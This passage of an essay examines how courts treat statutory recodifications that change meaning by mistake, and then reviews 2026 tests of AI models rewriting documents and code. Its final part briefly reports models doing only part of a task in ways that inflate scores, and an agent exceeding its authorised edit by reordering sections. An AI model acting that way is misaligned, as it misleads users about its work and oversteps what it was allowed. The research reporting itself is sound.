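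The court then argued that the Supreme Court had applied the presumption only to ambiguous wording. For example, the 1948 revision replaced "all suits of a civil nature at common law or in equity" with "all civil actions", and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that federal courts still could not hear certain family cases under the new phrase. A reader can take that phrase as shorthand for the old one, but nobody can take "1331 or 1346" as shorthand for nearly thirty sections. The court also relied on *United States v. Wells* (1997), where revisers had dropped the requirement that a false statement be "material". The Supreme Court enforced the shorter text, although the revisers had promised in their note that the substance would not change.

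This reading of the sentence is hard to fault, but the Fifth Circuit's treatment of the no-change clause is less convincing. The court followed the treatise's advice that a specific change prevails over a general assertion of no change. But the assurance in *Wells* was a reviser's note, while the one in 1984 was a section of the act, written specifically for that set of corrections. Congress enacted both the section numbers and the instruction about how to read them. The best defense of the Fifth Circuit's position is that a court told how to "construe" words can choose only among meanings the words can have, and these words have only one.

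The Fifth Circuit therefore uses the presumption to resolve unclear wording, while the Eleventh Circuit can also use it to correct clear wording when the history shows a mistake. *Cass* has the same outcome under both approaches.

The two courts disagree about the same statutory sentence, even though one case was about Medicare and the other about Social Security. In a separate Medicare case that July, the Fifth Circuit (2019) noted that the Medicare Act incorporates the provisions at issue in *Benjamin*. But the rulings differ less in practice than they appear to. The Eleventh Circuit added that Bayou Shores would have lost anyway because it had not finished its appeal within the department. The Fifth Circuit sent Benjamin's case back for the bankruptcy court to decide whether another sentence of the same subsection blocked him. It read that sentence as covering disputes over entitlement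 to benefits, so a complaint that the agency collected money unlawfully could fall outside it.

### Who has to read the repealed law

The main objection to the presumption is that people can't learn the law by reading the current statute. A lawyer for a bankrupt nursing home in Florida who looked up the jurisdictional bar would find two section numbers, neither of them for the bankruptcy section, and would be wrong to rely on them. To find the rule the court applied, the lawyer would need the 1939 act, the Judicial Code as it stood then, and the 1948 revision.

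Sullivan argues that this defeats the purpose of codification, which is to let a researcher find the law in one place and trust it. Several courts quote a standard treatise's statement that the text of an enacted title "need not be checked or verified" against the original, but under the presumption a careful lawyer has to check it.

A defender of the presumption can reply that ordinary people seldom depend on slips like these. Hardly anyone reads the code before acting, and Sullivan concedes that its real readers may be "ordinary lawyers". Those lawyers can follow a source note to an older act. The armed forces released the four captains in *Cass* against their will, so the captains did not choose how long they served. It is also hard to believe that anyone took over a nursing home because of a missing cross-reference.

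People may also rely on the old rule. Agencies, employers and experienced lawyers often know how a provision has worked for decades and don't reread it after a revision presented as changing nothing. The revision misleads them if courts apply its mistaken wording.

The reply is weakest in criminal law. Someone who checks the current text and does what it permits has a strong complaint if a court convicts them under the repealed version. Even when nobody relied on the drafting error, each successful argument from an old statute gives lawyers in later cases a reason to search for another, and their clients pay for the search.

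### Asking who made the edit

Daniel Listwa's *Uncovering the Codifier's Canon* (2017) proposes a different approach, which begins with who chose each feature of the code. The paper followed *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying evidence. The lead opinion relied partly on the section's heading and its place in Title 18, among provisions on records and documents.

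When Congress enacted Title 18 in 1948, it told readers to draw "no inference of a legislative construction" from a section's chapter or heading. The Revised Statutes of 1874 contained a similar rule about the placement of sections, and so do eleven other titles of the present code. Tobias Dorsey, a former House drafting attorney, concluded that the Supreme Court had ignored a direct order from Congress. The Court has cited one of these rules only once, in 1949.

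Listwa reads the order more narrowly. When Congress enacts a whole title, the codifiers have usually chosen the arrangement and many of the headings, so these reveal little about what Congress meant. When Congress later amends the title, its bill normally specifies the new section's placement and heading. Under Listwa's "codifier's canon," judges should give weight to placement and headings that Congress chose and ignore those that the codifiers added. Congress added the evidence law in *Yates* after it had enacted the title, so under this canon the Court could use the law's heading.

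Listwa and Flaherty, in *Interpreting Code* (2024), apply the canon to two Supreme Court decisions of 2023. They approve of the Court's use of the heading "aggravated identity theft" to narrow a broadly worded crime in *Dubin v. United States*, because Congress had supplied the heading in an amendment. In *Pugin v. Garland* the justices looked at the crimes grouped under the heading "obstruction of justice" in Title 18 to work out what that phrase means in an immigration law. Listwa and Flaherty think all the opinions relied on the grouping without considering the codifiers' part in it.

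The canon gives a reason why Congress would want such an order, while leaving some headings in the code useful. But the order's wording doesn't fit the canon well, because it covers the placement of any section, including those Congress placed itself. Dorsey would enforce the order as written, and another scholar, Gregory Sisk, would have Congress repeal it. Using the canon also requires finding out who placed each section and when, so it doesn't help a reader who has only the code.

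The same idea, applied to wording, would support the Eleventh Circuit if the editors alone had chosen "1331 or 1346". But by 1984 Congress had adopted the two numbers in an amendment of its own, copying a choice the editors had made eight years earlier. Listwa would have judges respect that kind of act.

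## Courts that enforce the revised words as enacted

Some courts follow the enacted-text rule, under which the clear words of an enacted code govern even where they depart from the source law, no matter who chose them or whether any legislator noticed the change. The rule doesn't require the legislature to have made the change in an amendment of its own, as Congress did when it copied the wrong section numbers into the Social Security Act. Owen (1999) set out the rule for the Texas Supreme Court in *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander*, a dispute over sales tax on packing materials. The Texas legislature twice passed bills to undo the decision, almost unanimously, but the governor vetoed both.

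### A refund claim under two texts

Fleming Foods, a wholesale grocer, paid sales tax to more than a dozen vendors, who passed it on to the state. In 1989 the Texas Comptroller, who collects the state's taxes, began auditing Fleming and eventually assessed it $353,996.57 in unpaid sales and use taxes. Fleming replied that for several years it had also paid tax on exempt packing materials, and it asked for refunds.

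The Tax Code set a four-year limit. During the audit, Fleming and the Comptroller signed a series of agreements extending it, and each entitled Fleming to "credits or refunds for the report periods that are extended." The vendors signed none of them, so it mattered whether the right to a refund belonged to Fleming or to the vendors.

Before 1981, the right to claim a sales tax refund from the state belonged to vendors. Article 1.11A of the old statutes let a person who had paid the tax "directly to the state" claim a refund, and under one of the Comptroller's rules, everyone else had to recover the money from the seller. A buyer could claim from the state only if the vendor assigned its right to the buyer. The Tax Code of 1981 replaced this with a section that let "the person who paid the tax" file the claim and omitted the words "directly to the state". The same act declared that "no substantive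 change in the law is intended by this Act."

Fleming had collected assignments from its vendors, but some of them came late. The two texts treat them as follows.

| When the vendor assigned its right | Source law | 1981 Tax Code |
|---|---|---|
| Within four years of the sale | Fleming may claim in the vendor's place | Fleming may claim in its own right |
| After four years, but before the extensions ran out | Too late | Fleming may claim in its own right |
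| After the extensions ran out, but within six months of the assessment becoming final | Too late | Fleming may claim in its own right |

Suppose Fleming paid a vendor $1,000 in tax on exempt boxes in January 1986, and the vendor assigned its right in March 1990. Under the source law, the vendor was not a party to any extension, so its right had expired in January 1990 and it had nothing left to assign. Under the code, Fleming didn't need the vendor's right because it had its own claim, which had not expired because Fleming had signed the extension.

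Under the outcome test, each text allows only one outcome on these facts, and the two outcomes are opposite. *Jones v. Fowler*, decided the year before, was different because the code could still mean what the old law had meant, even without the word "immediately". Owen drew the same distinction.

The rest of the code made it hard to argue that a vendor also "pays" the tax when it sends the money in, which would have been the Comptroller's best textual argument. Vendors "collect" the tax and hold it in trust, a "taxpayer" is a person liable for the tax, and the refund goes to the taxpayer from whom the vendor collected the tax. The court of appeals thought the words clearly favoured Fleming, even though it ruled against the company.

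The Supreme Court decided only that Fleming could ask for the refunds, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the state owed them.

### Why the old law did not come back

The court of appeals had followed the old words because the legislature had declared that it meant no change. The court had some authority for this in *Johnson v. City of Fort Worth* (1989), where the Texas Supreme Court wrote that when a nonsubstantive revision conflicts with a former statute, "the former statute will control." Owen answered that this remark had not decided *Johnson*, since the Court had found no substantive change in that case. That is a fair reading of the precedent. But the statement had stood for ten years while legislators passed revisions, and they had some reason to feel that the Court had changed how those revisions would be read.

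The Court reasoned in part that "it is the Legislature that adopts codifications, not the Legislative Council." The law that forbids the Texas Legislative Council to alter a statute's meaning binds the Council while it drafts, but it doesn't limit what the legislature can enact.

The legislature had also repealed article 1.11A, so there was no old rule left to apply. The Court remarked that the legislature could have kept the article in force and directed that it govern any conflict with the code, but had not done so. This isn't very attractive as drafting advice, because keeping the old statute in force behind every section of a code would leave readers with two sets of statutes, the problem the revision was supposed to end.

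The Court gave the no-change clause little weight because it was a general statement covering the whole code, while the refund sections dealt specifically with who may claim. It held that general statements of intent cannot "override the clear meaning of a new, more specific statute." Courts commonly prefer a specific rule to a general one on the same subject. But a no-change clause is an instruction about how to read all the other provisions, not a competing rule about refunds. If any specific provision can override it, it has an effect only where the wording is unclear. The Court seems to have accepted that result. California's clause on deadly weapons, which requires readers to interpret every provision as nonsubstantive, would be harder to set aside than the Texas sentence about what the legislature "intended".

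The Comptroller also relied on long practice. The rule requiring buyers to go back to the seller had stayed in force with little change after 1981, and the court of appeals inferred that the legislature had accepted it. The Supreme Court replied that courts can draw that inference only when a statute's meaning is doubtful and the legislature re-enacts it in much the same words. This statute was clear, and the legislature had changed its wording. The Comptroller had also adopted another rule that followed the new section and conflicted with the older rule.

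The Court also pointed to a 1983 amendment, which was not part of any recodification. It allowed "a taxpayer" and the Comptroller to agree to extend the time for refund claims, as Fleming later did. The Court thought the legislature appeared to have relied on the new wording, since the old law gave an indirect taxpayer no refund claim to extend. This is the weakest of the Court's points, because vendors and others who paid the state directly could use the amendment too. It would have made sense under either text, and nothing about it suggests that anyone had noticed the missing words. The amendment does illustrate a practical difficulty with reviving repealed law, though. Legislatures keep amending a code after they enact it, and a court that restores an old phrase may find that later amendments no longer fit.

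### Which mistakes a court will still correct

The Court left room to correct an obvious error, such as a typing mistake that drops a word, and to depart from the text where it would produce an absurd result. The revisers in *Fleming* had also dropped words, but their omission was not obvious. Anyone reading the federal code of 1874 could see that "persecuting" should have been "prosecuting", but "the person who paid the tax" is a complete and sensible phrase, and only a reader who compared it with article 1.11A would know that something was missing. Nor is it absurd to refund a tax to the company that bore the cost, since many states might choose that rule on purpose.

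The exceptions therefore cover only mistakes that make a reader stumble, not those that read well, which is awkward for a programme that aims to make statutes read well.

The words must also be clear "when the code in which they appear is read in its entirety", which gives some protection against a reviser's slip. In the Tax Code, the sections on filing a claim, time limits and hearings all supported the same reading. If a slip had affected one section and the neighbouring ones still assumed the old rule, a Texas court could find the code as a whole unclear and use the old law to settle its meaning.

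### The legislature's answer

Ten legislators had asked the Court, in a friend-of-the-court brief, to apply the old law whenever a revision changed it by mistake. Otherwise, they argued, the whole revision programme would suffer. Members vote for enormous codes without reading them because they believe that nothing in them is new, so a member who thinks a mistake may become law has a reason to hold the bill up. The Legislative Council joined the brief, according to the Office of House Bill Analysis' *H.B. 2809 77(R) Bill Analysis* (2001). The Court expressed sympathy but thought that letting repealed law override a clear code would do far more harm.

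The Texas House had meanwhile set up a Select Committee on Judicial Interpretations of Law to look for court decisions that called for legislation. Its *Interim Report to the 77th Texas Legislature* (2000) listed *Fleming Foods* first among decisions "clearly failing to properly implement legislative purposes". The committee referred the refund question to the members who handled taxes and the recodification question to the State Affairs Committee. An ordinary amendment could restore "directly to the state" to the Tax Code for future claims, but changing how courts read every revision would take a general law.

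Wolens proposed such a law in 2001 in *H.B. No. 2809*. Courts would have had to give a revised statute its earlier meaning, even where they found a change to be "direct, unambiguous, and irreconcilable with prior law". That phrase closely follows the Court's description of the refund sections. If a court found no direct evidence that the legislature wanted a change, it would have had to treat the change as a typographical error. This would have extended the Court's narrow exception to nearly every mistake a reviser could make. The bill also declared that *Fleming Foods* was inconsistent with the legislature's intent.

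Two other parts of the bill dealt with related problems. One concerned the word "person", which Texas defines throughout its codes to include government bodies. When a revision moved an old statute that made a "person" liable into a code, that definition began to apply to it, even if the reviser had changed none of its words. A few appeals courts concluded that the state had therefore given up its immunity from such suits. According to the Office of House Bill Analysis, those courts had not asked whether the law before codification made the government liable.

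The remaining part would have let a "revisor of statutes" at the Council make eleven kinds of small edit without a vote of the legislature, such as renumbering sections and correcting obvious misspellings. A revisor who doubted whether an edit was permitted would have had to propose it in a bill instead. The revisor would also have had to publish the exact wording and purpose of each planned edit and invite comments.

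*Establishing legislative intent for nonsubstantive revisions of statutes* (House Research Organization, 2001) reports that supporters of this part argued the revisor's changes would be nonsubstantive "by definition", because the revisor would have no authority to make any other kind. Opponents replied that the revisor could change the law inadvertently, and the supporters' argument is circular if it is meant to predict that this won't happen. The argument is stronger as a point of law. If an official edits a statute beyond their authority and no legislature votes on the edit, a court can treat the edit as void, and the old words remain in force. The mistake in the Tax Code was hard to undo because the legislature had voted for it.

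### Two vetoes

Governor Rick Perry vetoed the 2001 bill. The bill dealt with immunity and editing powers as well as *Fleming Foods*, so it is hard to tell from the veto alone which part prompted it.

The second attempt, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2038* (2009), was narrower. It covered only revisions that the Council had prepared and the legislature had declared nonsubstantive. It kept the rule that the old meaning survives even clear new words, and required "direct express evidence" of an intent to change the law. Without that evidence, a change would have "no effect". The bill added this both to the general rules for reading codes and to the statute that gives the Texas Supreme Court jurisdiction to interpret legislation. The Senate passed the bill 30–0 and the House 147–0.

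Under either bill, a court would have read "directly to the state" back into the Tax Code, and Fleming would have lost the late claims. The result in *Jones v. Fowler* would have been the same.

The sponsor relied partly on the state constitution, which requires the legislature to provide for revision of the laws and since 1986 has defined "revision" to include codifying statutes on different subjects without substantive change. The Senate Research Center's *S.B. 2038 Bill Analysis* (2009) argued that *Fleming Foods* complicated this duty. A stronger version of that argument is that the constitution exempts revisions from its usual rules for bills only because they are supposed to change nothing. If a revision makes a substantive change anyway and courts enforce it, the change becomes law without following those rules. The Court did not address this point in 1999.

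Opponents quoted in the House Research Organization's *Interpretation and application of nonsubstantive recodification bills* (2009) objected that a legislature should not dictate how judges read the law. Supporters replied that the bill applied to only one kind of statute. The objection would also apply to an act Texas already had, which is full of instructions on reading codes. One of them lets courts consider a statute's history even when its wording is not ambiguous. The bill was unusual because it told judges to disregard words that they themselves found clear.

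Perry vetoed it on 29 May 2009, and this time his reasons are on record. People may argue about how to interpret a law's words, he wrote in the veto message, but "they may not debate what those words are." Under the bill, he argued, judges could no longer apply the law "simply by looking at its plain text". Whittaker, in *Whatever Happened to SB 2038?*, replied that courts have always taken legislative intent into account. That is true, but it doesn't quite address Perry's point, because courts normally use intent to choose among meanings the words can bear, and the bill would have had them apply words no longer in the statute.

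SCOTXblog's *My last post buried the lede. My apologies. Here's another try* (2009) separately criticized the requirement of "direct express evidence" because the bill did not define the phrase and because the only statement of intent on which the whole legislature votes is the statute itself. The second objection works better against committee reports than against the no-change clause, since the legislature votes on that clause as part of the act.

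A unanimous legislature could have overridden the veto, but it did not try. Senator Robert Duncan, the bill's sponsor, had doubted that it would. SCOTXblog's *That Jurisdiction Bill… Vetoed* attributed this to a crowded end of session and to support that was "wide but not very deep".

### What Texas courts do with a revised statute

Both bills failed, so the 1999 rule stayed in place. A Texas court first asks whether the new words can reasonably mean what the old ones meant. If they can, the court may use the old law to interpret them, as it did in *Jones v. Fowler*. If they can't, the court applies the new code as enacted unless the error is obvious or the result is absurd.

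According to the Senate Research Center, judges, the attorney general and state agencies had cited *Fleming Foods* many times by 2009. Supporters of that year's bill also complained that in *Entergy*, a workers' compensation case, the Court had again declined to treat a declared intent as controlling, and SCOTXblog described the bill as a reaction to *Entergy*. According to an online edition of Owen's opinion in *Fleming Foods*, 570 cases now cite it. That number probably exaggerates the opinion's effect on recodifications, because courts can also cite it for the general rule that clear words govern. The number also doesn't measure how often a court has enforced a reviser's mistake.

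The rule also means the Council's regular update bill changes the law whenever it replaces a clear mistake with the old wording. Someone in Fleming's position would lose the right to claim, even though the Supreme Court had confirmed that right.

### Who relies on the words

The Court gave most weight to the argument that people must be able to rely on the code. It took this from *American Indemnity Co. v. City of Austin* (1922), where Chief Justice Cureton wrote that session laws are "for all practical purposes inaccessible to the average citizen". The Court reasoned that if repealed law could override a clear code, no provision would be safe to rely on, and people would have to find the old statute and compare the two to know the law.

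*American Indemnity* concerned a law that was unconstitutional because its caption did not describe it adequately. The legislature later re-enacted the same provision in a code, and the Texas Supreme Court held that the new enactment was valid and replaced the old one. No one claimed that a reviser had changed the meaning. The Court admitted in 1999 that the context was "somewhat different", and Cureton's language supports the later decision more than his holding does.

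Old statutes are also easier to find than they were in 1922, but the harder part is knowing when to look. Someone who reads "the person who paid the tax" has no reason to suspect that a stricter version ever existed. To be safe, they would have to check the history of every provision, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong.

*Statutory Construction* (Brannan, Wiley and Peacock, 2011), a guide for legislators from a free-market think tank in Texas, defended the decision on this ground and predicted that the bills would have sharply raised legal fees. It also warned that citizens would have to search "obscure floor debates". That warning is partly unfair, because the bills pointed courts to the earlier statute rather than to speeches. But a party who wanted to keep the new meaning would have needed direct evidence that the legislature intended it, and would have searched the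 debates for that evidence.

Fleming itself probably did not rely much on the code. It collected assignments from its vendors, which it would not have needed if it believed it could claim in its own right. This suggests that Fleming or its lawyers knew of the Comptroller's rule. If Fleming relied on anything, it was more likely the sentence about refunds in the extension agreements. Fleming did argue that it had relied on something to its detriment, but the Court did not need to decide the point. The case for the ruling therefore depends on its value to future readers of the code, not on Fleming's own reliance.

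Other people could have relied on the old rule. For most of the two decades before the decision, the Comptroller had been telling buyers to get their money back from sellers, and some sellers may have settled their accounts on that basis. But these people knew the subject and could read the new section as well as anyone. It seems fairer for the state that enacted a mistake to bear its cost than for the taxpayer who relied on it. This reasoning is less convincing when the mistake harms a private person and benefits the state.

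### Courts outside Texas

Owen cited two decisions from other states. In *State Farm v. Major* (1990), the Virginia Supreme Court held that deleting a word during a recodification plainly showed that the legislature meant to change the law. In *Roy v. Williams* (1978), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a provision of the state's code because codification was more than a reorganisation of existing laws.

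The Virginia and Delaware decisions support the Texas result for different reasons. The Virginia court inferred an intention from the missing word. That is reasonable when a legislature uses recodification to improve the law, but it could not have helped Fleming, because the Texas legislature had declared the opposite intention and no one seriously doubted it. The Delaware reasoning is closer to the Texas court's because it depends on the code's standing as law rather than on anyone's intention.

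*Nichols v. Rysavy* (1987) is the closest to *Fleming Foods* of the federal decisions that Sullivan collects. The parties cited Supreme Court authority for the federal presumption that a revision changes nothing, but the Eighth Circuit followed the "clear and definitive" text of the enacted code. Trial courts in Minnesota in 2003 and Ohio in 2010 refused to consult the original statute at all once Congress had enacted the title. That is stricter than the Texas rule, which lets a court look at the source law if it finds the code unclear, and it is hard to see what a judge gains by refusing to look.

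Some courts have gone further and treated a provision's absence from the code as a reason to ignore it. In *Schmitt v. City of Detroit* (2005), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that because Congress had enacted Title 5, the force of a provision in the original act depended on whether it had been codified. In 2000, a New York trial court declined to consider a provision that appeared in the Statutes at Large but only in a note in the code. These decisions extend the enacted-text rule beyond its rationale. Fleming won because the legislature had repealed the old words, but a provision that Congress passes and never repeals is law even if editors put it in a note, as they have done with several recent space laws.

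Courts also disagree about what it means when Congress drops a phrase while consolidating a statute by ordinary amendment. This kind of amendment resembles recodification, but Congress more clearly controls the drafting. In 2006 a Pennsylvania trial court held that Congress must have meant to widen the law by removing a phrase this way. In 2007 an Ohio trial court refused to find a change without a clear statement of one, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2009.

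### Sullivan's two steps

Sullivan proposes a compromise for federal courts, aimed at textualists, the judges who hold that a statute's enacted words govern rather than the purposes behind them. Such judges have reasons to favour both texts. The enacted code is formally the law, but unelected staff wrote it, while the original came from Congress itself. The "two texts canon" takes the texts in order:

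1. If the enacted code is clear on the question, the court follows it, even where a change made during codification is what made it clear.
2. If the code is ambiguous or silent, the court may interpret it, but not in a way that contradicts the original text.

The Fourth Circuit begins with the original and lets it prevail if it is clear and quite different. Sullivan begins with the code, so a clear original can't displace clear enacted words. Even at the second step, the original can only rule out some readings of the code, not replace it, and if the original was itself ambiguous, it may rule out none.

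The table applies the canon to four revisions. Two are from Texas, where the canon isn't meant to apply, but they show how it works. The third comes from *Newton v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2006), where the original statute had listed particular types of certificate.

| Words before and after | Is the enacted text clear? | Result under the canon |
|---|---|---|
| "immediately preceding" became "preceding" | No | The old wording excludes Fowler's claim |
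| "directly to the state" disappeared | Yes | Fleming may claim a refund |
| A list of certificates became "certificates issued under this chapter" | Probably | The provision covers every such certificate |
| The clause on contrary state law disappeared from Section 1983 | Silent on immunities, according to Sullivan | No qualified immunity |

The Tenth Circuit decided the certificates case the other way, keeping to the old list because the revising act's title described it as making no substantive change. If that decision seems sensible, it is a reason to hesitate over the canon's first step, which would make an unexplained simplification binding.

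Baude argued that courts that enforce the revisers' accidental addition of "and laws" to Section 1983 should enforce their accidental deletion too. Under the canon, courts can treat the two differently. The added words govern at the first step because they are clear, but the deletion left the statute silent, so the original text limits what courts may read into that silence.

It is hard to tell silence from clear general words. In *Fleming Foods*, too, revisers removed a phrase and left a sentence that made sense without it. One could describe the Tax Code as silent on whether a payment has to be direct, and then article 1.11A would bar Fleming's claim at the second step. The natural reply is that "the person who paid the tax" already settles who may claim. But Section 1983 makes "every person" liable, which seems to settle who must pay. On this reading, the canon's first step rules out qualified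 immunity without reference to the original. Sullivan needs the original only because the Supreme Court has read the general words of Section 1983 as leaving room for unstated defences, and a tax collector could ask a court to read the Tax Code the same way.

Judges will also disagree about what is clear, as they did over the reservists' pay. Under the canon, a court considers the original statute only if it finds the code unclear. A cautious lawyer who can't predict that finding has to read both texts, so the canon reduces the work of searching old statutes without removing it.

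Its democratic argument also has a gap. Sullivan wants courts to protect what Congress wrote from changes by staff whose work Congress barely reviews. But a staff member's clear mistake has no more democratic legitimacy than an ambiguous one, and courts would enforce the clear mistake at the first step. That step has to rest on the Texas court's formal justification that the legislature voted for the words and readers are entitled to believe them.

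## How well AI systems rewrite without changing meaning

An AI system's errors are easier to count than a human reviser's, because researchers can tell the system to rearrange hundreds of documents without losing anything, then compare the results with the originals by computer. Most of these tests use business files, program code or essays rather than statutes.

### The round-trip test

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the model doesn't need. A token is a word or part of one.

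Every task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. In one environment, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, it merges the files into one, ordered by date. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts. Laban told VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models "do not know whether a task is a forward or backward step". This method saves experts a great deal of work, because nobody has to write out the correct version of the split accounts.

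The researchers wrote a comparison program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the score. A model loses no points for writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but it does for writing 800 g. A reviser works to a similar standard, but nobody can list in advance everything that matters in a statute, as they can for a recipe, because a statute's content includes its effect on cases that nobody has thought of yet.

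Each model made ten round trips in a row (20 interactions), with each trip starting from the previous trip's output. The table shows the percentage of content that survived for six of the models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
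| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25 percent on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50 percent. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 performed almost equally well after one round trip but very differently after ten, so a short trial can fail to predict how well a model will do on a long job.

Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98 percent at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 fields. The programming language Python was the only field for which most models (17 of 19) were ready. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that models do best in fields where a computer can check their answers during training. Statutes have some of the structure of program code, such as definitions and cross-references, but nobody can run a statute to check that it still works.

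### How the content was lost

Most documents survived most round trips nearly intact and then lost a lot at once, although the averages suggest gradual loss. About 80 percent of the total loss came from single round trips in which a document lost ten points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these in 38 percent of its runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55 percent. Someone who checked a few edits and found them perfect could easily have missed a damaging one.

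Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. A disposition table, for example, would miss them. Recodification also involves a lot of restructuring, and models did worse at restructuring a whole document, by splitting, merging or classifying its parts, than at making local changes to the text.

GPT 5.4 preserved less of longer documents, which matters because statutes are long. After two interactions, it kept 97 percent of a 1,000-token document and 90 percent of a 10,000-token one. After twenty, it kept 91 and 60 percent. A recodification isn't a chain of twenty edits to the same short file, but the scores after two interactions aren't clearly the fairer comparison, because a reviser working on a whole title would have to divide it into many pieces and edit most of them more than once.

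In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code. With these tools, the models did about six points worse on average after 20 interactions, though GPT 5.4 lost only three. An agent that moves a paragraph by command can't garble it, but the models often rewrote files themselves instead, although the newer ones made more use of code.

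The researchers describe their tools as basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated checks and field-specific software. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

### An AI judge of changed meaning

The 52 comparison programs took a lot of work, so the researchers tested whether a model could do the comparing instead. They showed GPT 5.4 thousands of pairs of documents and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how closely the documents in each pair matched in meaning. They then calculated how well its ranking of the pairs agreed with the programs' ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

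The correlation was 0.63 for all pairs, but many of those were easy to judge because the damaged document was much shorter or longer than the original. For pairs of similar length, it fell to 0.47, so the judge's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. AI judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, as the Texas Family Code would have without the word "immediately".

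This comparison treats the purpose-built programs as correct, so the judge lost marks wherever it was right and a program was wrong. The judge also had to give each whole document a single score. A model that had to list every difference and explain its effect might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What a round trip can't show

A model can get a high score without doing the task well. For example, merging the accounts again is easier if the model split them into only two files instead of ten. Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to classify about 12,400 steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 94 percent of the steps, including 17 percent in which they had attempted only part of it. The scores may therefore somewhat overstate how well the models did.

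The round-trip results may also exaggerate how much is lost in ordinary work. A user who wants accounts split by expense type seldom asks to have them merged again, but the test counts a mistake in merging as heavily as one in splitting. It can't show which of the two steps went wrong. In its note, Microsoft calls this a stress test and says it doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted.

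For recodification, the test's largest gap is that it only uses edits that can be exactly reversed. Sorting sections by subject can be reversed if the model also keeps a record of the old order, but rewriting a section in plain English can't, because many different originals could have led to the same plain version. So the test covers something like the rearranging that Oregon allows its editors to do, but not the redrafting that Texas expects of its revisers.

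The test also doesn't measure whether anyone authorised a change. *RevGuard* (2026), which proposes a system of controls for AI editing, gives the example of an agent asked to change a paper's title. The request doesn't specify what else in the files the agent may change. An agent could preserve every fact in the paper and still exceed its instructions by reordering the sections. *RevGuard* therefore scores authorisation and preservation separately. In one experiment, Git, a standard tool for combining changes to files, merged planted faults of both kinds without reporting a conflict.

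### Results on newer models

The newest models in DELEGATE-52 date from about March 2026, and their makers have since replaced them. Final scores had been rising fast, from 14.7 percent for GPT 4o to 71.5 percent for GPT 5.4, with 16 months between the versions tested. Current models would very probably score higher than those in the table above, but there seems to be no published rerun on models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 to show by how much.

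Later tests of document editing suggest that the problem persisted after the spring. *DocOps* (2026), from July, found that agents did substantially worse as tasks grew longer and required them to keep a document's structure intact. In November, *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word files. Many struggled with single operations, and even the best did worse when it had to combine several in the same document. The test documents were built for the purpose, so the scores don't predict how often an agent would fail on ordinary office files.

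*WordInferBench* (2026) tested six agent systems on Word documents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52. It scores the requested edit separately from the preservation of everything else, and a document passes on preservation only if the evaluator finds no difference in the other items it checks. This standard is much closer to a reviser's duty than a percentage is, because a statute book that kept only 98 percent of its content would be a disaster.

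Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which includes late-2026 models, tests how well agents extend programs in stages, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. Under the strict measure, GPT-6 Astra solved about 16 percent of the checkpoints and Opus 5.5 about 14 percent. These agents were adding to programs, so their failures show how hard it is to build on earlier work but are little evidence of how well they would restate a finished text.

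### Restructuring program code

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what the program does. It is the closest counterpart to recodification that researchers can test on a large scale, because they can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models either to simplify short Python programs or to make them run faster. The instructions told the models to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. A fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of varied inputs, then produced 1,000 or 2,000 inputs for each program. If *C* is the original program, *C′* the rewritten one and *I* the set of inputs, the rewrite passed only if

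*C*(*i*) = *C′*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*.

This is nearly the same as the outcome test for a substantive change in a statute, with inputs in place of facts. It is simpler because these programs give one result for each input, while an ambiguous statute allows several for the same facts. Like the outcome test, it can prove that a rewrite changed something but can't rule out a change.

| Stage | Rewrites |
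|---|---|
| Generated by the six models | 4,368 |
| Left after removing those that timed out or wouldn't compile | 3,538 |
| Behaved differently from the original on at least one input | 933 |
| Behaved differently but passed all the existing tests | 202 |

The share of rewrites that changed a program's behaviour ranged from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 35 percent for Codestral. About 22 percent of the faulty rewrites passed the tests that came with the programs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this figure is not the failure rate across all rewrites. The 202 faulty rewrites that passed were about 6 percent of all 3,538 rewrites. If all the faithful rewrites also passed, a programmer who accepted every passing rewrite would be wrong about one time in fourteen.

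More tests hardly helped. The tests missed about 22 percent of the faulty rewrites both in a set of programs with about 21 tests per problem and in a set with three. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests exercised the same parts of the program. A reviser in 1872 who checked the civil rights statute against every common type of lawsuit could likewise have kept testing the same parts of the statute.

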